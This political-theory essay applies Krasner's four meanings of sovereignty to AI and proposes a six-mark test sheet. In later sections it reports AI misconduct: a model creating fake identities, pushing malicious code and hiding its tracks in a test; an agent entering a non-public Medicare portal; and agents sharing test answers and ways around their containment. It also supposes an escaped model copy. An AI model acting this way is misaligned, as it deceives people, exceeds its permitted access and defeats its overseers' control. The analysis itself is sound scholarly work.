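# Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty as a test of whether an AI is an international actor

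## The four meanings of sovereignty, and why control differs from authority

Sovereignty usually means a state's right to govern itself, which includes making and enforcing law in its territory and dealing with other states as their equal. The idea took shape in early modern Europe, and every member of the United Nations now claims sovereignty. It is also a rough guide to who counts as an international actor, meaning an entity whose own decisions affect world politics and that others must take into account. The usual example is the sovereign state, though whether an actor needs sovereignty at all is disputed. Autonomous AI systems, which choose and carry out actions over long periods without step-by-step human direction, may be a new kind of actor. But the question of whether an AI could be sovereign has no answer as it stands, because the word has several meanings, and an entity can be sovereign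 in one sense without being sovereign in the others.

The best-known attempt to sort out those uses comes from Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist at Stanford University. When Krasner wrote *Sovereignty* (1999), many scholars held that globalization was eroding sovereignty because governments could no longer manage the money, people and information crossing their borders. Others held that sovereignty remained strong, since governments still recognized one another as equals and even collapsed states kept their legal standing. Krasner argued that the two camps were not really disagreeing, because one was describing what governments could do and the other what status they had. A state can lose much of its ability to control what crosses its borders and still keep its full legal status.

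Krasner distinguished four meanings of sovereignty: domestic, interdependence, Westphalian and international legal. All four are about states, so applying them to an AI is a reconstruction that Krasner did not propose. His typology is already used in debates about AI, where *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies it to classify what governments mean by "AI sovereignty". In that paper, the sovereign is still a state, and AI is something the state wants to build or regulate.

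### The definitions

Domestic sovereignty is the organization of political authority within a polity (a body of people under a common authority) and how effectively that authority controls what happens there. For example, most residents of Canada accept that their parliament may tax their income, and the tax office collects most of the money. If either the acceptance or the collection failed, Canada's domestic sovereignty would be weaker. This is the oldest of the four meanings. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, traces it to Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during religious wars in their countries. Both wanted a single, highly centralized authority against which nobody had a right to revolt. No state has ever fully achieved this, and Krasner's definition does not require it. A federation can have as much domestic sovereignty as a monarchy, and he points out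 that centralized states have not been noticeably more orderly.

Interdependence sovereignty is the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders, including goods, capital, people, ideas and diseases. Customs officers exercise it when they seize smuggled cigarettes at an airport. Globalization pessimists had this meaning in mind when they argued that governments could not run an effective monetary policy while capital moved freely, could not control knowledge once the Internet existed, and could not protect public health when an infected traveler could reach another continent within a day. Krasner observes that nobody in this debate denied that states have a right to manage their borders. He writes, "The issue here is not one of authority but rather of control." Some critics doubt that border control should be called sovereignty at all, but Krasner was cataloguing how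 people use the word.

Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside actors from a polity's authority structures. In most countries, no foreign government has a say in who sits on the highest court. But France and Spain appoint members of Andorra's highest court, so Andorra's Westphalian sovereignty is incomplete, however well the court works.

Outside pressure alone does not breach sovereignty in this sense. A small state that drops an alliance because a large neighbor might attack is responding to the neighbor's power, but its own institutions still make the decision. The neighbor does breach the state's sovereignty if it picks the ministers or writes the constitution. Krasner's example is Czechoslovakia after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. Its policies followed from institutions and personnel that Moscow had imposed, rather than from an independent government's assessment of external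 threats.

International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as a juridically independent equal. Iceland has fewer than half a million inhabitants, yet it signs treaties with the United States as a legal equal. Krasner's basic rule is that states recognize juridically independent territorial entities that can enter into voluntary agreements. He compares states to individuals under domestic law, who are free and equal in that each may enter into binding contracts. Almost any agreement, even a very unequal one, is compatible with international legal sovereignty if nobody coerced the state into it. The definition doesn't specify how many other states must recognize an entity, which is why cases like Taiwan's are hard.

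### Authority and control

These definitions depend on two ideas, authority and control. Authority is a right to act or to rule, acknowledged by others. Control is the ability to bring about or prevent something, with or without a right to do so.

Somalia in 1999 illustrates the difference between control and authority. The U.S. Department of State's (2000) human rights report describes militiamen who controlled roads through checkpoints and kept members of other groups from passing. In March 1999, a warlord tried to collect taxes at a roadblock in north Mogadishu, setting off a battle between clans that left at least 40 people dead. A customs officer at a border also demands money, and travelers may resent it just as much, but they normally accept that the officer is entitled to ask. That acceptance gives the officer authority and makes the payment a tax rather than a toll, and force alone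 cannot produce it.

Krasner's four meanings divide along this line as follows.

| Meaning | Authority | Control | What it takes for a state to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International legal | Yes | No | Other states recognize it as a juridically independent equal |
| Westphalian | Yes | No | No outside actor has a place in its authority structures |
| Domestic | Yes | Yes | People accept its right to rule, and its officials can make the rules stick |
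| Interdependence | No | Yes | Its officials can regulate what crosses the border |

Krasner defines Westphalian sovereignty as the exclusion of external authority both *de jure* and *de facto*, that is, by legal right and in fact. It concerns authority rather than control, even though a state can lose it through military force as well as by treaty, because it depends on who has a place in the structures that make binding decisions. A government that can barely enforce its own laws may therefore have full Westphalian sovereignty, while an efficient police state that takes its orders from abroad has very little.

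The domestic row is the only one with two entries, authority and control, and an entity can have one without the other. A government may have the loyalty of its citizens but no working police force, while an occupying army may be obeyed by people who feel no loyalty to it. A single yes or no answer to whether an entity has "domestic sovereignty" will therefore often mislead.

### How the four come apart

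Krasner claims that the four meanings of sovereignty do not always apply together, so the distinction between them is more than a matter of definition. He calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together", and each case he uses to support this separates a different pair of meanings.

Somalia in the 1990s had international recognition but almost no other form of sovereignty. Its domestic sovereignty had collapsed. It had been without a central government since President Mohamed Siad Barre fled in 1991, and according to the U.S. Department of State, in 1999 no group controlled more than a fraction of the territory and there was no national court system. Its interdependence sovereignty had also collapsed, as armed groups used Somali territory to launch attacks into Ethiopia and Ethiopian troops crossed into Somalia to fight them.

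Yet other states still regarded Somalia as a state. In its *Statement made on behalf of the Security Council, at the 4066th meeting* (1999), the UN Security Council committed itself to a settlement that would respect the country's sovereignty, territorial integrity, political independence and unity. A United Nations press release from the same day (1999) reports that the Secretary-General recommended sending aid to the safer areas "even before a central government" existed, to promote Somalia's sovereignty. On Krasner's view, the Council was referring to a legal status, which Somalia still had. If sovereignty had only one meaning, these references to it would make little sense, because Somalia had no government to be sovereign. Other states accepted no one as entitled to use Somalia's legal status. One result was that most Somalis could not get the documents they needed to travel abroad.

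*Questions of Sovereignty* (Ibrahim and Majid, 2024) discusses Somalia's election to the Security Council in June 2024, when its recognized government still controlled only part of its territory. Somaliland, in the northwest, had the opposite problem in 1999. It had a parliament, functioning civil courts and ministries, but not the recognition its leaders had been seeking since 1991.

Krasner's further claim about Somalia is shakier. He suggests that its Westphalian sovereignty could survive the loss of its borders, so long as no external actor tried to influence its domestic authority structures. But the U.S. Department of State reports that repeated Ethiopian intervention helped maintain order in one southern region, and that Ethiopian soldiers killed two people when they fired on Somalis protesting the occupation of their town. One could argue in Krasner's defense that Ethiopia was chasing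 armed opponents, not trying to govern Somalia. Even so, calling Somalia's Westphalian sovereignty intact seems generous. It also seems odd to credit a country with keeping foreigners out of its authority structures when it had so few. The definition seems to imply that an entity can have Westphalian sovereignty simply because no outsider has tried to take it away.

Eastern Europe during the Cold War shows that a state can be recognized without being independent. Poland, Hungary, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria all had international legal sovereignty, and they signed and ratified treaties in their own names. They lacked Westphalian sovereignty because the Soviet Union dictated their institutions and much of their policy. Krasner notes that Poland's minister of defense was for a time a marshal in the Soviet army. The five countries' armies answered to communist parties that the Soviet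 party had penetrated. These states still ran schools and guarded their frontiers closely, so they had considerable control even though the authority behind it was not their own.

The members of the European Union have also given up some Westphalian sovereignty, but voluntarily. By treaty they created institutions that stand above their national governments, such as the European Court of Justice, and accepted a voting system in which a majority can bind a member that voted against it. They could do this only because other states recognized them as competent to make treaties. In Krasner's terms, they used their international legal sovereignty to compromise their Westphalian sovereignty. Britain's departure in 2020 is evidence that a member can take back the authority it gave up. Poland in 1958 had no such option, and a test based only on whether outsiders have authority within a state would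 miss this difference.

Krasner does assert one link among the four meanings. A state that loses control of its borders will probably lose some control inside them as well. In his example, a government that cannot stop illegal drugs from coming in is unlikely to stop people from using them. This further loss is likely but does not follow by definition, and it affects only the control half of domestic sovereignty. A government that cannot stop smuggling still has the right to forbid it.

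In *Abiding Sovereignty*, another 2001 essay, Krasner accepts that a loss of control can lead to a crisis of authority, but he adds that such a crisis is necessary, not sufficient, for new authority structures to develop. Where new arrangements do appear, such as international policing, he expects them to exist alongside conventional states rather than replace them. A newcomer may therefore take over control that a government has lost, as the Somali militias did, without necessarily gaining the right to exercise it.

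### Organized hypocrisy

Krasner rejects the ideas that sovereignty is a fiction and that it was once solid but has since decayed, though the cases above might suggest either. The subtitle of his 1999 book is *Organized Hypocrisy*, by which he means the presence of longstanding norms that people frequently violate. He took the idea from the organization theorist Nils Brunsson. Leaders who must satisfy several audiences routinely say one thing and do another. The temptation is especially strong in world politics because states differ greatly in power, rulers answer to domestic publics with different values, and no higher authority exists to settle which rule applies. The rules also conflict with one another. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 endorsed non-intervention in its sixth principle and human rights in its seventh, and Western governments then used the seventh to press the Soviet Union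 about its treatment of its own citizens.

This kind of hypocrisy can produce strange figures. By September 1987, the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments, East Germany 16, and the United States six. These counts clearly don't reflect how well the three countries treated their people.

The breaches Krasner collects date back at least to the nineteenth century. When the Ottoman Empire faced default in 1881, it handed some of its revenues, including the salt and tobacco monopolies, to an administration controlled by its foreign bondholders. By 1912 that administration had over eight thousand employees. Greece accepted a control commission of the great powers after losing a war with Turkey in 1897. The commission had absolute control over the revenues that would pay Greece's debts, and one member of the Greek parliament complained that it suspended the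 country's independence. He had a point if independence means Westphalian sovereignty, but Greece was still a state and still made treaties.

Krasner sorts breaches of sovereignty into four kinds. In conventions, such as human rights accords, rulers make commitments that don't depend on what anyone else does. In contracts, such as loans with conditions, each side's performance depends on the other's. Coercion occurs when a stronger state makes a threat that the target could in principle defy, and imposition occurs when the target is too weak to refuse. Conventions and contracts leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off, while coercion and imposition leave someone worse off. Under this scheme, the European Union's treaties are contracts, and Soviet domination of Poland was imposition.

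Krasner concedes that he picked many of his cases because they were violations, so they cannot be used to estimate how common violations are. He therefore also looks at the major peace settlements from 1648 to the Dayton Accords of 1995, which he did not select in that way, and finds that every one breached the model somehow. These settlements are better evidence, but they probably overstate how often states meddle in quieter times, because we would expect victors to meddle with losers when making peace. The breaches are also uneven across the four meanings. Rulers have usually, though not always, honored international legal sovereignty, while they have treated Westphalian sovereignty "in a much more provisional way".

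The norms of sovereignty persist even when states violate them. Krasner contrasts them with the rules of chess. A player who moves a bishop straight ahead instead of diagonally is no longer playing chess, but nobody concludes that a state has ceased to exist because its ruler lets foreign bondholders run the customs house. Even in *Sharing Sovereignty*, a 2004 essay arguing that the conventional rules no longer worked for badly governed and collapsed states, Krasner observed that governments had rarely challenged those rules in principle. The fair comparison for an AI is therefore with states as they are, many of which would fail a demand for complete sovereignty in all four senses.

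### From Westphalian to Vattelian

Krasner used the term "Westphalian" in 1999 because everyone else did. It refers to the Peace of Westphalia, the two treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, which textbooks often treat as the start of the system of independent states. In the 2001 article he replaced the term with "Vattelian", arguing that the treaties had almost nothing to do with keeping outsiders out.

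The details support his view. Sweden, one of the victors, took its new lands on the Baltic as fiefs of the Holy Roman Empire, with seats in the Empire's assembly, which was a medieval arrangement. The treaties required German princes to let Lutherans in Catholic states and Catholics in Lutheran ones worship at home and educate their children in their own faith. France and Sweden guaranteed these terms, which gave them a standing excuse to interfere in Germany. One clause let the princes make alliances with foreign powers, and defenders of the traditional story cite it as evidence. But it is one sentence in a treaty of 128 provisions, it forbade alliances against the Emperor, and the stronger princes had already been making alliances with foreign powers for a century.

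The principle of non-intervention came a century later, from the jurists Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel. In his *Law of Nations* of 1758, Vattel wrote that "no state has the smallest right to interfere in the government of another." He condemned the Spaniards who tried the Inca ruler Atahualpa for killing his own subjects and having several wives, because Atahualpa was not answerable to them for either. Latin American governments, which had reason to fear intervention, championed the principle in the nineteenth century. The United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s.

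"Westphalian" and "Vattelian" sovereignty both mean the exclusion of outside actors from a polity's authority structures. "Vattelian" is the newer and better label, though *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* still uses "Westphalian" in 2026. Vattel himself was less strict than the doctrine that now carries his name. He held that any foreign power might help an oppressed people who had risen against a tyrant and asked for assistance, and he approved of the Dutch expedition against James II of England on those grounds. He also accepted that a state could give others a right to intervene in its government by treaty, so long as they kept to the treaty's express terms. By that standard, European Union members have done nothing irregular, even though Krasner counts their treaties as a compromise of Vattelian sovereignty.

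### Control without an acknowledged right

Most of Krasner's examples start with a state that has an acknowledged right and describe what it lost or gave away. Somalia kept its legal standing as its government lost control. Greece signed over its customs revenue and was still a recognized state. An AI would start with control and no acknowledged right. Suppose a system decides which messages, payments and programs may enter a network that millions of people depend on, and nobody can overrule it. It would control something much like a border, but no constitution or treaty would have given it the right to do so, and the people who use the network might not believe it had that right. Its position would be closer to that of the militia on the Mogadishu road than to that of any member of the United Nations, though it might exercise control far more effectively than the militia. What kind of sovereignty,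 if any, can an entity have if it has control but nobody acknowledges its right to it?

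## Before testing: which entity is judged, and how the definitions are adapted

Suppose a bank in Kenya uses an AI system to screen incoming payments. An American company built the system, the bank runs it, and the servers are in Ireland. The system then blocks every payment from Uganda. This is control over what crosses a border, but the entity exercising it could be the AI, the company that built it, the bank, or a government that pressured one of them. Krasner's definitions can't settle which, because they are written for a state that has already been identified. Before applying them to an AI, we have to decide which entity to judge, whether it acts on its own account, and what words like "territory" could mean for something that has none.

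### "Sovereign AI" and an AI's own sovereignty

When politicians and companies talk about "sovereign AI", they almost always mean AI that a state commands. The chip designer Nvidia, which sells much of the hardware, defines it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In this definition, the nation is sovereign and the AI is a resource. An AI could be "sovereign" in this sense without having any sovereignty of its own, and the more completely a state commands it, the less sovereignty it can have.

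*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* sorts these national ambitions by Krasner's four meanings. Governments pursue interdependence sovereignty when they try to control data crossing their borders. The European Union, for example, supports "sovereign clouds" that keep data inside the EU, and South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards. The paper classes authority over data and infrastructure within a country, along with economic security, as domestic sovereignty. One of its examples involves Indigenous nations in Canada rather than a state. Since 1998, they have asserted a right to own and control their own data, against the claims of the federal government.

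The paper puts the fear that foreign AI models will shape a country's language, culture and politics under Westphalian sovereignty. OpenAI's GPT-4 once described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. The South Korean government does not share that view, and the description spurred Korean efforts to build national models. The paper puts alliances through which countries show they are serious technological powers under international legal sovereignty. Singapore and Rwanda, for instance, wrote an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries.

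The first two applications fit Krasner's definitions well, but the other two are loose. GPT-4's answer about Dokdo may have annoyed officials in Seoul, but it gave no outsider a place in South Korea's authority structures. Rwanda did not gain recognition as a state by helping to write a guide to AI, because it had been recognized long before. This looseness matters little in the paper, which is about how governments and companies use the language of sovereignty, but it would ruin a test. If any foreign influence could breach Westphalian sovereignty, no state would have it, and lacking it would not distinguish an AI from a state.

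The paper comes closest to describing a non-state sovereign when it discusses cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the global market, and a provider can cut a customer off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. The paper calls this control and "arguably, even sovereignty", citing the German political theorist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. By Krasner's definitions, the ability to cut off customers is control without any acknowledged right to rule them. That control belongs to Microsoft, and AI systems don't gain any of it by running on Microsoft's servers.

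*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock 2024) uses "sovereign AI" in the usual sense for most of the essay, but notes near the end that the phrase would mean something entirely different if AI agents came to pursue goals that neither governments nor companies controlled. Krasner's meanings could then apply to the AI itself, which is the case that needs a test.

### Whose power is it?

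AI systems in world politics mostly act for someone else. Srivastava and Bullock list many examples of governments using AI to guide weapons, watch their populations and catch fraudulent Medicare claims, and of companies using it to trade shares, screen job applicants and plan shipping routes. In each case the AI adds to power that a government or company already had. A tax office that uses AI to catch more evaders increases its domestic control, but the AI has not acquired the power to tax.

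If someone can withdraw or overrule a power that an AI exercises at will, the power counts as theirs, and the AI has only delegated control. This rule is not Krasner's, but it matches the way we talk about his cases. For example, employees collected Ottoman revenues for the foreign bondholders, but nobody would say that those employees had taken over Ottoman finances.

Consumer agents that buy things and send messages through a person's accounts are a good test of the rule because they can look very independent. OpenAI launched its version, dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user chooses to connect. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price drop of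 $300 on a television its user bought a few weeks ago. The dot checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Even if the store deals only with software, the refund claim belongs to the user, who also decides whether to make it.

Users can often let software act without asking each time. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, lists options from denying an action to always allowing actions of a supported kind. A user who picks "always allow" no longer approves each action but can still disconnect the account. A saved approval also doesn't override an employer's restrictions, the permissions set by the app's provider, or OpenAI's safety protections. The user, the employer, the provider and OpenAI can therefore each stop the agent in some way. The agent has none of this power, although it may be hard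 to say how the other four divide it.

"At will" has to mean by an ordinary decision, such as changing a password, giving an order or cutting off the electricity. Winning a war doesn't count, because a large army could overrule the government of almost any small state, and Luxembourg's customs service doesn't belong to France. A process that takes years doesn't count either. British voters chose to leave the European Union in 2016, and Britain left in 2020, so the EU's institutions held powers that Britain could not take back at will.

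Some cases are harder to judge because shutting down the AI would cause serious harm. A company might be able to shut down an AI that runs a payment network, but doing so would leave millions of people unable to buy food. If the company would still do it in a serious dispute with the AI, the AI's control is still delegated. If the harm would be so great that the company would give in every time, it seems wrong to keep calling the power the company's. In some cases between these two, nobody, perhaps not even the company, will know what the company would do.

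The host state can be a further obstacle to an AI's own control. Police in a well-governed country can enter a data center with a warrant and turn off the machines, so if all of a system's servers are in that country, the host can take away any control the system has. Police can also raid almost any warehouse without being the ones who run it, but their power to do so would count against a manager's claim to be sovereign there. A system with copies in forty countries would be harder for any one government to stop, and an agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers would be harder for its operator to stop.

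Srivastava and Bullock describe a range of human involvement, from humans who start and control a task, through humans who delegate it but can stop it, to humans who take no active part. Involvement alone is too simple a test, because an owner who takes no active part may still be able to turn the system off. Trading algorithms, for example, place bids without anyone approving each one, and high-frequency trading probably played a prominent role in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by 1,000 points. The trading firms owned those algorithms and could shut them down, so the algorithms' control was delegated even during the minutes when nobody was exercising judgment over it.

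The opposite mistake is to assume that a human involved in the process is in charge of it. Erskine (2024), a scholar of international relations writing in *AI and the future of IR*, gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry that South Korea tested in the demilitarized zone. It can find and track targets by itself, but it fires only after an operator enters a password and then gives a manual command. Erskine warns that people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, so the operator may come to feel that they merely receive instructions. The sentry's power is still delegated, since the operator can refuse. But if an operator has approved every target for years, their ability to refuse is untested. The best evidence of delegated control is a case where someone successfully overruled the system.

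### Does the system act on its own account?

A system that nobody can stop may still have no aims of its own. If a program keeps deleting files on thousands of computers after its only operator has died, it is out of control in the everyday sense, but it is still carrying out the operator's plan. It is no more an international actor than a drifting naval mine is. The reverse is also possible. Erskine considers a soldier ordered at gunpoint to shoot a civilian. The soldier isn't free, but she can still reflect on what she is doing and has reasons of her own.

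Erskine says the program lacks "reflexive autonomy". The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can search for, track and engage targets by itself, is autonomous only in a very weak sense, because it reacts as its designers arranged. To be responsible for what it does, a machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise the code it started with, and to act for its own reasons. Until a machine can do this, its plans and preferences remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators. In 2024, Erskine found no AI system that met this standard.

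Erskine counts most states and large companies as agents, so being non-human does not rule out an AI. Their decision procedures can commit the whole body to a course that some or even all of its members opposed, and they can review their own past conduct. Failed states don't qualify, because they lack such procedures. By that reasoning, Somalia in 1999 was a recognized state but not an agent, so an entity can have at least one kind of sovereignty without being able to act at all. Other states maintained Somalia's legal status. Nobody is doing this for an AI, so an AI would have to gain any sovereignty by acting.

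AI systems now do many things that nobody told them to do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. The model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie reads this as evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal it was given. The model probably still falls short of Erskine's standard, because it devised its own means but the testers set its goal.

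However, Erskine's standard is meant for deciding whom to blame, and it may be too strict for judging sovereignty. People don't choose their deepest aims from scratch either. A lower standard seems more suitable, under which the system must settle questions that nobody has settled for it and keep to its answers when its maker or operator would prefer others. Mythos 5 arguably met the first requirement during the test. Even if it met both, the testers could presumably have ended the test, and any control the model had would still have been delegated.

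Some kinds of sovereignty also require a right, and it isn't obvious that an AI can hold one. Fourie's classification of agency helps here because it separates moral from legal agency. It also separates individual from collective agents and human from non-human ones, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls legal agency conventional for non-human collectives, such as states and companies, but controversial for a non-human individual, which is what a single AI would be. The law has long accepted agents that aren't human, but states and companies have people in them and an AI may not.

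Legal standing also comes in degrees. A newborn is a legal person with rights but can't sign a contract. Fourie therefore separates legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create them through one's own actions. An AI with a newborn's status would not be eligible for international legal sovereignty, because Krasner's basic rule requires an entity that can enter into voluntary agreements.

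Fourie also points out that employees remain legal agents while they carry out the roles their company gives them. This is a good reply to the objection that an AI working for a company can't be an agent, but it doesn't show that the AI has any power of its own. A bank clerk who approves a loan is an agent with rights, but the money belongs to the bank and the clerk's manager can refuse the next loan. The comparison also overstates the AI's independence, because a clerk, unlike the AI, can resign.

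### Strict and functional readings

Krasner's definitions mention territory, borders and public authorities, and a strict reading keeps these terms. Even an AI that acts on its own account and that nobody can overrule has no territory, no borders to control and no public authority for outsiders to interfere with, unless it has taken over a country's government. Most AI candidates therefore fail on this reading before anyone examines the evidence. The result is correct, but it shows only what we already knew, that an AI isn't a state.

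A functional reading replaces those words with non-territorial counterparts that have similar functions. Relaxing the requirement of territory has some precedent, since Krasner notes that states have sometimes recognized entities that lacked territory or juridical independence. But he proposed no counterparts for a computer network, so the ones below are new, and each loses part of the original meaning.

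Replacing territory with a network and its users, the obvious substitute, produces something more like a tribe or a church than a state. Krasner takes territoriality to mean that authority covers a geographic space, whereas in a tribal order it covers a group of people. French law applies to everyone in France, including tourists and people who despise the government, while a network's rules apply only to its users, most of whom signed up. Land also normally belongs to one state at a time, but a person can use several networks at once.

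We can replace the border with the points where a system accepts or refuses messages, payments and programs. This keeps the idea of controlling entry but applies it to far fewer things, since money and ideas can enter a network but physical goods and diseases cannot. The control may also be easy to avoid, because someone refused by one payment network may just use another. A traveler refused by Canada can't get into Canada by applying to another country.

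Under the functional reading, a public authority is whoever makes rules that bind everyone on the network, which loses the sense of "public". A customs officer holds an office that would exist without her, and she is supposed to use it on behalf of the community. An AI that guards a network might serve its users, its maker or nothing in particular. If we no longer require the authority to be public at all, a gang that controls a mountain pass has interdependence sovereignty. Krasner treats this kind of sovereignty as a matter of control only, so some readers will accept that result. But his definition refers to the ability of public authorities, so the functional reading should at least require general rules that the system applies to everyone.

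Finally, a polity becomes any body of agents under a common authority, which could mean human users or a population of AI agents. Human users of a network may have nothing in common except its terms of service. If ten thousand copies of one model all accept the authority of another copy, this may show only that their developer trained them to, so their acceptance means less than that of people who could have thought otherwise.

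If we loosen all four of Krasner's definitions at once, any large website passes the test. For example, an online marketplace for secondhand furniture decides who may log in and what they may sell. All its users have clicked a button to accept its rules, and most follow them. No foreign government chooses its moderators. The marketplace therefore seems to have three of the four kinds of sovereignty.

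Two precautions prevent this. One is to apply the rule about delegated control first. The marketplace's software has no control of its own, because its owners can rewrite it at any time, and the owners must obey the courts. The other is to accept a substitute only where leaving is hard, so that the rules bind people who would rather not follow them. A network that millions of people depend on for wages and medicine might qualify, but a furniture website wouldn't. How hard leaving has to be is a matter of judgment. States also vary in how hard they are to leave, and a rich person can leave most of them quite easily.

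Recognition is different because states confer it, and they could in principle confer it on an AI. A functional reading can drop Krasner's requirement that the recognized entity be territorial, but the recognition still has to come from states, because counting recognition by companies or other AIs would measure popularity instead.

Anyone who applies the test should report both readings and name the substitutes used. People will be tempted to drop the condition from a finding such as "it has interdependence sovereignty if a payment network counts as a territory", which would make it a very different claim.

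### A sheet with six marks

The following sheet gives six marks for Krasner's four meanings, because domestic sovereignty can split into authority and control, and Westphalian sovereignty into exclusion in fact and exclusion by right. The sheet is also new to this report and is justified only by its usefulness. For each item, the last column gives a case that lacks it, to show that states and armies fail these tests too.

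| Mark | Question | A case without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence control | Does it regulate what crosses its border, or enters its network? | Somalia in 1999 |
| Domestic authority | Do those under its rules accept its right to make them? | An occupying army |
| Domestic control | Do those under its rules actually follow them? | A popular government with no police |
| Westphalian exclusion in fact | Do outsiders in practice have no place in its authority structures? | Poland in the 1950s |
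| Westphalian exclusion by right | Does it have an acknowledged right to keep outsiders out of them? | Andorra, whose arrangements let France and Spain appoint judges |
| Recognition | Do states recognize it as a juridically independent equal? | Somaliland in 1999 |

A state can have either of the two Westphalian marks without the other. Poland had a right to run its own affairs, but Moscow interfered in them. Canada was in the opposite position until 1982. The British Parliament still had the legal power to amend Canada's constitution, but by then it acted only when Canada asked. An AI could be in an extreme version of Canada's position. If a copy of a model escaped and its developer could neither find it nor influence it, the copy would have exclusion in fact, though the developer would still legally own the model.

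Each mark can be yes, partly, no or untested. "Untested" is useful mainly for Westphalian exclusion in fact, since an entity may be free of interference only because nobody has tried to interfere. If the AI's control turns out to be delegated, its mark is no, and the sheet should name whoever holds the power.

Every mark also needs a note of which activities and people it covers, and how many people. Even a state's authority varies by subject. Krasner's example is the exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea in which the coastal state controls commercial activities such as seabed mining but not shipping. An AI might likewise control which programs run on a network but not the payments that pass through it.

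The other note records how long the system stays in control. The Mogadishu roadblock and the Canadian tax office both collected money, but the tax office will still be there next year. Locking an operator out of a server for forty minutes is alarming, and security staff should know about it, but it is different from keeping the operator out for ten years while people build their lives around the system's rules. The number of decisions a system makes is a poor measure of duration because software can act thousands of times in a minute.

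## Testing interdependence sovereignty: who decides what crosses a border

An AI is more likely to earn the mark for interdependence control than any of the other five on the sheet. Interdependence sovereignty is the only one of Krasner's four meanings that concerns only control, so an AI could earn this mark even if every government and user denied its right to regulate anything. Control alone could not earn it recognition, which only states can grant, or domestic authority, which depends on what the people under its rules believe.

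Software is also suited to deciding what crosses a border. In a 2001 *Foreign Policy* article, Krasner lists things that states struggle to control at their borders, "from coffee to cocaine" and from Hollywood movies to capital flows. Movies and money now travel mostly as data, which a program can check as it arrives. Coffee and cocaine still come in containers, and a program can choose which ones an officer opens.

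An AI wouldn't have to control what crosses a border perfectly, because states never have. Krasner points out in the same article that Martin Luther's ideas spread throughout Europe within a decade, and no monarch could contain them. Screening that misses a lot may still work better than what many governments have managed.

### Crossing, weakening and regulating

Suppose a smuggler gets cocaine into Australia by hiding it in a container of coffee. If thousands of smugglers do the same and customs can't keep up, together they weaken Australia's control of its border. But none of them decides what anyone else may bring in. If a tourist lands the next day with an undeclared sausage, a customs officer decides whether he keeps it. Only the officer is regulating the border in the sense Krasner's definition requires.

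Regulating a border includes letting things across it. Singapore admits an enormous amount of cargo, but under rules that it wrote and can change, so its open port is no sign of weak control. *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?* (2001), a review essay by the political scientist Daniel Philpott that covers Krasner's book, describes interdependence sovereignty as a government's ability to seal its borders. That wording suggests, misleadingly, that a closed country must have more of it than an open one.

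When a state loses control over what crosses its border, another party sometimes gains it. Mexican cartels began by crossing the border and now regulate part of the traffic over it. They charge other traffickers a fee to move drugs through territory they dominate, and they punish those who don't pay. But control can also disappear without anyone gaining it. A traveler who carries a virus past an airport's health checks weakens the state's control, although neither the traveler nor the virus acquires any. People often mistake weakening for regulating because they assume that when one party loses control, another must gain it.

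To regulate what crosses a border, an AI would have to decide what other people, companies or programs can send across it, and do so regularly enough that they have to take its decisions into account. An AI that decides only its own movements is at most evading someone else's controls, as a smuggler does.

### AI agents in other countries' systems

In 2026, AI agents accessed several outside systems without permission, some of them in other countries. On June 19, an agent that OpenAI was running internally got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was assigned to research medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australian agency responsible that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal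 information.

Data crossed Australia's border when it left a government system without the government's consent. The delay in reporting the breach also suggests that Australia's control was weak. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the agency until September 10, almost twelve weeks after it happened. The team emailed an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia could hardly regulate a flow it didn't know about. But the agent did not regulate it either, because it took some data for its own task and made no rule about who else could use the portal.

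The other well-known case sounds more like a seizure of power. In May, OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The agents used the site to swap answers to test questions and share ways around the limits meant to contain them. Deccan Chronicle mentions thousands of agents, while Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* (2026) mentions several hundred.

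"Takeover" is a misleading word for this. Anyone can edit DSEwiki, so the agents barely had a border to cross. Leaving thousands of messages there might drive other users away, but it doesn't let the agents decide who else may post. The site's owner told Euractiv that it felt like an old-fashioned troll attack. The agents probably weakened OpenAI's own border instead, since they were sharing ways to evade its restrictions.

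More cases turned up within days. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes activity on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and on a site where the FBI publishes crime statistics. The FBI case didn't involve a national border, since both the company and the site are American. Independent researchers found these incidents, which suggests that neither OpenAI nor any government knew everywhere the agents had been.

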